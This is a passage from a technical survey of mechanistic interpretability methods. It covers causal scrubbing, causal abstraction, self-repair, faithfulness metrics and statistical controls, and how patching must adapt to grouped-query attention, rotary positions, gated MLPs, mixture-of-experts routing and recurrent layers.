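The largest weights sometimes help to show what a feature responds to. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they pointed to fragments of Chinese characters. They were misleading for a feature that fires on line breaks in code. That feature depended on the surrounding code, and strong negative weights stopped it from firing on other whitespace. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, which could be mistaken for evidence that it tracks position, but a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost cancelled them.

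Ablating the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.33, and ablating the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07. (A nat is a unit of log-probability.) The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range and could not be told apart by their effectiveness.

Even after this filtering, far too many weights remained to read. In a random sample, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent were positive by a statistically clear margin, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the useful effect, but that is still some 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even at this size. Turner and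 colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring weights would make the model much sparser. They think it would help more to find different units, for example by grouping tokens by language or part of speech, so that one connection could replace many.

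## Testing whether a causal analysis is complete

A researcher with white-box access can set any activation to any value, and so can run any experiment on the model, but it is still hard to decide which results would justify calling an analysis complete. Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality test which components belong to a circuit. A circuit can meet all three while the researcher is wrong about what its components compute. Two formal standards, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, also test the researcher's explanation of what the components compute. Both check whether the explanation correctly predicts which interventions will change the output and which will not.

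### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of the computation and assigns parts of the model to its steps. The test then replaces every activation that the hypothesis allows it to replace. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. On every connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, insert the activation from a randomly chosen prompt.
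2. On every connection that the hypothesis includes, insert the activation from a different prompt for which the receiving step should have the same value.
3. Run the model with all these replacements and measure its loss.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. When the input is 6, the test can replace the node's activation with its activation for 18. The output should stay the same if the node detects only whether the number is even. If the node also encodes the number's size, and later layers use it, the model's predictions should get worse.

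The result is the average increase in loss:

$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{scrubbed}}(x))] - \mathbb{E}[L(f(x))].$$

According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), a large increase means the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong. A small increase is harder to interpret, because scrubbing could improve some predictions and damage others by the same amount. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to evaluating circuits, avoids this problem by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so can't cancel out.

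Causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). Ordinary ablation changes only what lies outside the circuit. Few circuits pass the stricter test. OpenAI trained its weight-sparse models to have small, readable circuits, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

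The paper defends mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to overrate a circuit. That is plausible on average, but ablating heads that make the right answer less likely can raise a score.

Passing causal scrubbing shows that a hypothesis is sufficient to explain the behaviour. *Mechanistic Validity* notes that passing doesn't show that the hypothesis is the only sufficient one, or that its variables have the right names. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the method can misidentify correlated features. If every even number in the test prompts were also greater than 10, a node that detects large numbers would pass as a detector of even numbers.

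### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares the model with a simpler algorithm that might explain it. Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. The researcher assigns a separate group of the model's variables to each variable in the algorithm and may leave some unassigned, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out. A map $\tau$ translates the model's state into the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the model if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $I$,

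$$\tau\big(N(x, I)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(I)\big),$$

where $N(x, I)$ is the state of the model after the intervention and $A(x, \omega(I))$ is the state of the algorithm after the matching one.

A task from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, makes a small example. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm sets $p = 1$ if the first pair matches and $q = 1$ if the second does, with 0 otherwise, and answers yes if $p = q$. Suppose that a network stores these results in two neurons as

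$$n_1 = p + q, \qquad n_2 = q - p,$$

and answers yes when $n_2 = 0$.

The base input "cat, cat, dog, fox" gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the neurons are (1, −1) and the answer is no. The source input "owl, hen, pig, pig" gives $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so the neurons are (1, 1) and the answer is also no. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes $p$ from the source, both values are 0 and the answer is yes. The network must also answer yes after a matching swap. The last column of the table extends the test to all 16 combinations of $p$ and $q$ in the two inputs.

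| What the researcher swaps | Neurons after the swap | Network's answer | Agreement with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, −1) | No | 8 of 16 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 1) | No | 8 of 16 |
| Both neurons | (1, 1) | No | 8 of 16 |
| The value $(n_1 - n_2)/2$, which equals $p$ | (0, 0) | Yes | 16 of 16 |

No choice of neurons passes the test, but if the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the network agrees with the algorithm on every combination. Distributed alignment search uses training to search for such rotations. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree.

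The test can also reject a rival algorithm. Suppose the value the researcher swaps were a copy of the first item, and the network did all the comparing later. With "owl, owl, pig, pig" as the source, the swap would replace "cat" with "owl" in the base input, so neither pair would match and the answer would be yes. The network still answers no, because $p$ is 1 in both inputs.

Researchers cannot test every possible intervention on a real model, so they usually intervene only with activations that actual inputs produce. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of three formal tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The third test falls between them and checks agreement only one step after each intervention.

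### Components that compensate for damage

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if later components compensate, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect, and other researchers call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of it to the normalisation step and part to late neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

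Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation are counterweights, which oppose the signal all the time and stop when it disappears. Suppose that a neuron adds 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron lowers the logit difference by 2. A backup that stays silent until the neuron is gone and then adds 1 would also produce a drop of 2, so a full ablation can't distinguish the two. Halving the neuron's signal can, because the logit difference then falls by 1 with the counterweight but by 1.5 with the silent backup.

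Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. Their models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from four families, judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the signal in these core neurons, they modelled the contribution of a later unit $r$ as a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

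The signal has its normal strength at $\lambda = 1$, is neutral between true and false at 0, and has the value it would have for the opposite statement at −1. A negative $\gamma_r$ makes the unit a counterweight.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the values at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

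This is good evidence that much compensation is already present before any ablation, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and the line holds only between −1 and 1. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 didn't fit the line.

In either case, a researcher with white-box access can freeze later components at their normal values to measure what a neuron contributes without the compensation, or ablate the neuron and its suspected backups together. This takes more runs and a search for the right combinations of components.

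### Scores that depend on the intervention

Miller and colleagues showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured a similar dependence in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced one layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways, swapped the remaining units' values between pairs of images, and checked whether the reduced network still gave the same answer as the original. Each unit had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

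| How Asiaee reduced the layer | Agreement with 10% swaps | Agreement with 50% swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, even a random half of the units agreed with the original 95% of the time. A score that high would look impressive on its own, so judging it requires the random baseline. The choice of measure made no statistically distinguishable difference at swap rates of up to 20%. At 50%, however, one reduced network scored 0.674 when Asiaee counted matching answers and 0.578 with a capped Kullback–Leibler divergence.

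Such scores are still meaningful, since each measures how the model behaves under a particular kind of disturbance. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds. Researchers can't treat one faithfulness score as a property of the circuit alone, because it also depends on the disturbance.

### Several explanations that all pass

Many explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to search exhaustively. It computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly and 159 perfect mappings between the network and candidate algorithms. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because the evidence does not determine a single answer.

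*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the OR circuit to show how this happens and how a better test can help. When A and B each copy the input, A alone, B alone, and both together are all perfectly faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine whether to choose A or B, and neither does any other general preference for simplicity, because the two are interchangeable.

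Setting single nodes by hand resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B does not include A, so it outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Adding interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly but cannot increase it.

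Adding interventions is the best reply to Méloux and colleagues, but the researcher has to know which ones to add. They are obvious in the OR circuit, but in a large model backup paths may operate only in some contexts, and the researcher may not know where to look. High interchange intervention accuracy doesn't show that the analysis is complete either, since an incompatible algorithm can score just as well.

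Which of two equally good circuits is right may not matter to a researcher who wants to predict or control a behaviour on familiar inputs, but it matters for knowing what the model will do in new situations, because explanations whose predictions match on the tested inputs can differ elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of whichever one a method happened to return.

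### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Another weakness of causal abstraction comes from the map between the model and the algorithm. A rotation was enough in the example with two neurons, but the definition also permits non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task.

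The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and for every possible answer, each layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complex map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by identifying the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer, and selecting an activation that makes the network give that answer.

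Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to pick the answer. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy, although these models could not do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, but the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

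The experiments did not succeed with every algorithm. On the task with two pairs of items, even non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy when matching a network to an algorithm that just copies the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. The non-linear maps for the indirect-object task also failed when the test prompts used names absent from training. This suggests that testing on new names is a useful check, since a map that has only memorised its training data should fail on them.

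Many researchers would answer that they allow only linear maps. This is a reasonable default, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But a search limited to linear maps will miss any variable that a model does store non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

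Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly follows "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". A neuron is then added that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping the combined direction between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" then changes "is" to "are". Someone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

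The subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is similar, but their misleading direction used a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Here, the model constantly uses the direction that changes the verb, so comparing that direction with ordinary activity may not reveal the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also used trained linear maps to find such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a high score under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

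In the invented model, a researcher could expose the false feature by swapping only the part of the direction that affects later layers. This part carries no information about gender, so the verb would stay the same. In a real model, the direction that separates the inputs may also affect later layers, and it may be impossible to split the two parts cleanly.

### Controls with random networks

*The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability methods, including causal ones, make an error when they find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Its title refers to a comparable error in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of places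 at once.

The paper's own experiments cover only probes. Probes for positive or negative film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For causal methods, the paper relies on Méloux and colleagues' small networks and on the non-linear maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. That evidence shows that causal methods can produce false discoveries, but not how often they do so when a researcher patches heads in a trained language model. Vig and colleagues ran a random-weights control in 2020, and their pattern of gender effects disappeared in a randomised copy of GPT-2 small.

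Different controls rule out different alternatives:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The architecture alone produces the result |
| Randomise one block | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | Any set of directions would do as well |
| Shuffle the labels | The method can fit meaningless answers |
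| Use a partly trained version | The result appears before the model has the ability |

To turn such a control into a test, the researcher applies the same method to $B$ altered networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number scoring at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 altered networks scores as well as the original, $\hat{p} = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The controls can take little compute, since rotating activations or randomising one block requires no training. Repeating a full circuit search 20 times would take considerably more.

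A random network is also an awkward comparison for circuits. Its outputs don't favour the right answer, so the usual faithfulness ratio would divide by a number close to zero. Random sets of components in the trained model are often a better baseline. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends them after testing single-head ablations in GPT-2 small. For a causal claim, it requires researchers to check that the code removes the intended head, use a continuous measure that still has room to fall, and compare the head with random heads from the same layer on data that wasn't used to choose it. Room to fall matters for negative results too, because ablating an important head can't lower accuracy that is already at its minimum.

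Beating a control shows only that the result depends on something the network learned, and two incompatible circuits could both pass this test.

### Putting a margin of error on a circuit

Many studies report faithfulness as a single number without a margin of error. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, supplies one. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then samples from them and gives each run a score between 0 and 1. For a number of runs $n$ chosen in advance, the true average lies within

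$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs.

This formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because random variation will eventually make them look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 runs from 0.030 to 0.070. A more efficient version adapts to how much the scores vary, and reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small.

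With that version, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification, using the recovery score from activation patching, capped between 0 and 1. Certifying that the 13-head circuit had an average recovery of at least 90% took 102 runs, and certifying 95% took 357. Certifying the three name movers alone at 90% took 110 runs.

The name-mover circuit received such a certificate even though it is incomplete. Restoring these heads brings the answer back because they write it, but the circuit leaves out all the earlier heads that determine which name they copy. The certificate is correct about the recovery score but does not establish whether the circuit is complete. Asiaee makes the same distinction, describing the method as solving estimation (measuring a quantity reliably) but not identification (choosing an explanation that captures the real causal structure).

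Searching through many components creates another problem, because the best of 144 heads may have scored well partly by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of heads, so a 5% rate becomes about 0.035% for each. Asiaee's method also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, then weights the results so the average still describes the original population. This helped find failures, but roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify one reduced network that was already highly faithful.

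Shi and colleagues (2024) added formal hypothesis tests to criteria for evaluating circuits, such as faithfulness. *The Dead Salmons* calls their work the closest existing version of the practice it recommends.

### What more computing or access would solve

More compute would remove some of these limits. Researchers could reduce margins of error, run controls, and ablate more components together, which is the main remedy for self-repair. In a small model, they could test all 67 million subsets of a 26-head circuit, but they could not test all of the roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For anything larger than a toy network, researchers will always have to choose which combinations to test.

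More access would help in fewer cases, since someone with the weights can already intervene anywhere in the model. The main exception is the training record. Comparing a circuit across partly trained versions of the same model requires checkpoints, which developers may not release with the final weights.

Full access to a model and more computing would not determine which disturbances an explanation ought to survive, or how complex the map between the model and an algorithm may be. Researchers have to make those choices based on the purpose of the analysis and evidence about how models store information. If two explanations agree on every intervention a researcher counts as relevant, running more of those interventions can't distinguish them. With unrestricted non-linear maps, more computing would make the problem worse, because researchers could train maps that fit more algorithms to the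 same network.

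## What must be known about a model's architecture

An intervention tests a hypothesis only if it changes the quantity the researcher means to change, and to find that quantity, the researcher must know how the model computes it. Much of the research on circuits used GPT-2 small, but most open models now resemble Meta's Llama. The *Architecture Adapter Specification*, a guide to adding models to the widely used tracing library TransformerLens, shows how the two designs differ.

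| Part | GPT-2 | Llama and similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Token positions | A learned vector added to the residual stream | A rotation of the queries and keys |
| Queries, keys and values | One combined matrix | Separate matrices, often with keys and values shared between heads |
| MLP input | One matrix | Two matrices, called gate and up |
| Name of the list of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |

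Code written for one design can change the wrong quantity in the other, often without producing an error message.

### Normalisation

Each block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the model rescales the stream once more before computing the logits. RMSNorm divides the stream $h$, which has $d$ entries, by its typical size and multiplies the result by learned weights $g$:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

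LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Because $r$ depends on the whole residual stream, one component's direct effect on a logit depends on what every other component wrote to it.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and a logit equals the first entry divided by $r$, the root mean square of the entries. Then $r = 3.54$ and the logit is 0.85. Ablating B lowers $r$ to 2.12 and raises the logit to 1.41, even though B writes nothing to the first entry.

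To measure how much each component contributes directly to a logit, researchers hold $r$ at its value from the original run. B's contribution is then zero, and the contributions of all components add up to the logit. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that does this and reports any gap between the sum and the true value. To measure the effect of removing B, researchers have to let $r$ change.

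Software can also alter the weights around a normalisation step. Older versions of TransformerLens merged $g$ into the next matrix and centred some of the weights by default, while version 3 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user requests this processing. The processing preserves the model's predictions but changes its activations, so the same hook can return different numbers in the two versions. Code that computes contributions to the logits and was written for processed weights gives wrong results on unprocessed ones.

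### Patching one head when heads share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, which Raschka traces to a 2023 paper, several heads share one set of keys and values but each has its own queries. This reduces how much the model stores while generating text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) lists 32 query heads per layer for both Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, with 8 shared key-value sets in Llama and 2 in GLM. Replacing one key vector therefore affects four heads in Llama and 16 in GLM.

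Head numbers can also be misleading. In the older implementation of TransformerLens, the key and value hooks have one slot for each group of heads that share keys and values, unless the user turns on a setting that gives each head its own slot. Counting from zero, slot 5 of Llama's query hook belongs to head 5, but slot 5 of its key hook serves heads 20 to 23.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how to patch a single head in such a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text. Each layer has 32 heads of width 128 and 8 sets of keys and values. Head 13 shares its keys and values with heads 12, 14 and 15, and its output fills entries 1,664 to 1,791 of the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer's output matrix. In the table, the target is the run that the researcher changes, and the source is the run that supplies the new values.

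| What the patch tests | What to replace for head 13 | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the head contributes | Its 128 output entries, before the output matrix | The other 3,968 entries |
| What the head looks for | Its query at the chosen token | All keys and values |
| Which tokens match its query | Its attention scores, recomputed from the target's query and the source's keys | The stored keys, which the other three heads still use |
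| What it reads from those tokens | Its output, adjusted for the source's values | The stored values and the head's attention weights |

The adjustment in the last row is

$$o_{\text{new}} = o + \sum_s \alpha_s\,(v_s^{\text{source}} - v_s),$$

where $o$ is the head's output, $\alpha_s$ its attention weight on token $s$, and $v_s$ the value it reads there. If the head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token and one entry of that token's value changes from 2 to 5, the matching entry of the output rises by 1.8.

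Replacing the output is the simplest choice, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches head outputs to avoid the problem of shared keys and values. The other patches can show why the output changed. In the image experiments, each picture had four panels with a lettered shape in each, and the model had to name the letter inside a given shape. Replacing the queries of 32 heads with those from the source run changed which panel the heads attended to, so in 74.0% of cases the model named the letter that the target picture had in the panel the source run asked about. Replacing the heads' values instead changed which letter they retrieved, so in 93.7% of cases the model named the letter that the source picture had in the panel the target run asked about.

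Patching one head can also understate its importance. *A Implies B* (2024) notes that in Mistral-7B, the other heads in a group may function similarly and outweigh the patched one. It therefore also patched all four heads of each group together, which helped identify two more heads for its circuit.

Sharing goes further in multi-head latent attention, where the keys and values of all heads come from one compressed vector per token. Replacing this vector therefore changes the keys and values of every head in the layer. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) measured how much corrupting the input changed the vector and weighted this by the drop in the answer's probability. The paper describes the resulting scores as correlational because it did not restore the clean vector.

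### Rotated positions and gated neurons

Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score between a query at $m$ and a key at $n$ is proportional to

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}k,$$

which depends on the distance between the two positions.

Copying a key after rotary position embedding has been applied causes an error when prompts differ in length. Suppose a researcher saves a rotated key from position 10 of one prompt and inserts it at position 14 of another. For a query at position 20, the token is 6 places away, but the head computes the score as if the token were 10 places away. To avoid this, the researcher can use prompts of equal length, save the key before its rotation, or rotate it by another four positions. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* could safely replace rotated queries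 because its prompts matched token by token.

Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys but not values or the residual stream, so the latter two are easier to patch from one position to another. In GPT-2, however, the residual stream includes a position vector, so patching it into a different position also carries over information about the original position.

Gated MLPs complicate patching of neurons, because each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

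$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\,u_j.$$

The neuron's activation is the product $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\,u_j$, where $g_j$ comes from the gate matrix, $u_j$ comes from the up matrix, and SiLU is a smooth function that brings most negative numbers close to zero. Suppose $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)$ is 2 and $u_j$ is 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. The activation is then 6 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring only the gate factor raises the activation from 1 to 2, and restoring only $u_j$ raises it from 1 to 3. These separate gains add up to 3 of the missing 5, because the other 2 appear only when both factors are restored together. A researcher who wants to test the neuron should therefore patch the product, which the output matrix takes as input.

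Standard names can hide the difference between gated and ungated MLPs. In TransformerLens, the MLP matrix called "in" is the only input matrix in GPT-2 but the up matrix in Llama. The same hook therefore captures a neuron's whole input in GPT-2 but only one of two factors in Llama.

### Patches that change which experts run

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts in each layer and runs only the $k$ with the highest scores. The block's output is

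$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_e\, E_e(h),$$

where $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e$ its weight. A patch in an earlier layer changes $h$, which can change the scores and therefore the experts.

Suppose a router runs one expert at a time and always gives it a weight of 1. Expert A scores 1.02 and adds 2 to the logit difference, while expert B scores 1.00 and would subtract 1. If a patch lowers A's score by 0.05, B runs instead and the logit difference falls by 3. The gradient through the router is zero, so attribution patching would estimate no effect from the switch.

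Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this error in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. They replaced experts in up to three layers at the last token of multiple-choice questions, then compared the true change in a logit difference with the change predicted by Zhang and Wang's five-step correction. They repeated the test while holding the choice of experts in later layers fixed.

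| Later layers | Average error, Qwen3.6 | Average error, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose other experts | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Restricted to their original experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Fixing the experts preserved over 90% of the average effect, so the error did not disappear merely because there was less to predict. Using 20 steps instead of five hardly helped. Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the effect of expert switches. It reduced the error by 60% to 63% on three sets of questions in Qwen and by 22% to 47% in Gemma. But their current implementation takes more compute than running the edited model, so exact tests are still better for these interventions.

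Patching a mixture-of-experts model with free routing measures the patch's total effect, including any switches between experts it causes, while holding the routing fixed measures only the effect through the experts that originally ran. Researchers should therefore state which they used.

Holding the routing fixed makes it possible to isolate one expert's contribution, as Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and restored the clean output of a whole expert block at the last token. To test a single expert, they removed it from the block without choosing a replacement or adjusting the other experts' routing weights, and took the change in the block's output as the expert's contribution $c_e$. They then added $c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noisy})$ to the block's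 output in the noisy run. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and tested them on another 128.

| Measure | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 2 |
| Gain in logit difference from restoring the block | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert's gain minus that of other active experts | 0.40 | −0.18 |

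One expert in Qwen accounted for about half of the block's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the active pair did better than random pairs of experts. Successfully patching the block therefore didn't show whether a single expert was responsible.

Lu and colleagues intervened at the last token, so their results cover only a late stage of recall. Meng and colleagues had traced the recall itself to the subject's tokens. The chosen expert in Qwen never restored the right answer to first place. The two models also differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts.

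A researcher can also intervene on the router. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) sets a chosen expert's score above or below all the others, then lets the model select experts and compute their weights as usual. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores.

### Memory without attention

Recurrent layers, including those in state-space models such as Mamba, carry information between tokens in a state of fixed size. In simplified form, the state after token $t$ is

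$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + U_t,$$

where $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains and $U_t$ is what the new token adds. There are no attention weights to inspect or block. Patching the residual stream at one token also leaves everything that earlier tokens added to the state in place. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found that the recurrent states of Mamba models hold intermediate concepts, so they need tracing as well as the stream.

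Some transformer methods also work on Mamba. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) patched activations during factual recall and found strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, as in transformers. But Mamba had no component that acted only at that site, as MLP outputs do in transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted attention blocking by cutting the flow of information from chosen tokens. It found that Mamba-1 relied strongly on the final token, while Mamba-2 drew more evenly on the prompt.

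The same intervention can have different effects in two versions of Mamba. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), setting a gate to 1 in Mamba-1 sets the input to the SiLU function, so the gate multiplies by 0.73. In Mamba-2, it sets the multiplier itself to 1. The study also found that two almost entirely different sets of Mamba-2 heads could produce equally large effects, so a large effect did not identify a unique location.

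Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Pruning showed that the lookup first succeeded at one particular attention layer, so they intervened on the three recurrent layers just before it:

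- **Removing their output** cut that attention layer's weight on the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated.
- **Transplanting their output** at the last token from a prompt about another key made the model give that key's value in 99% of cases.

Intervening on single recurrent layers had little effect, except for removing the model's first one. A layer-by-layer sweep would therefore have missed the block that determined which pair the model looked up. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had less redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13%.

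Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had the models read some text, discarded either the recurrent state or the keys and values stored by the attention layers, and then asked a question. With only the keys and values, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items but almost never followed an instruction to answer in another language. With only the recurrent state, they retrieved no items, but kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at following the language instruction.

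Discarding one memory puts the model in an unnatural state, which may explain some of the losses. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text, written in the language of the second. This is stronger evidence because both memories came from ordinary runs.

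The two studies' findings on whether recurrence matters for retrieval can be reconciled. Zeng and colleagues found that recurrent layers carry the question, meaning which key to look up. Afendulev and colleagues discarded a memory before the question arrived, so the recurrent layers could still process the question afterwards and direct attention to the stored pairs.

### Stored states and rounding

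When a model generates text, it normally processes the prompt once, caches the keys and values, and then processes only the newest token at each step. If a hook changes the residual stream at token 5 after layer 10, the later layers compute that token's keys and values from the changed stream. These stay in the cache for the rest of the reply, even if the researcher removes the hook.

The hook doesn't automatically affect new tokens, so Ferrara compares two durations for the intervention. In one condition it continues while the model processes a follow-up question, and in the other it stops before the question. During generation with a cache, each step receives only one token, so a hook on the last position acts on a different token every time. A control run must start with a fresh cache, because a reused one may contain the effects of the patch.

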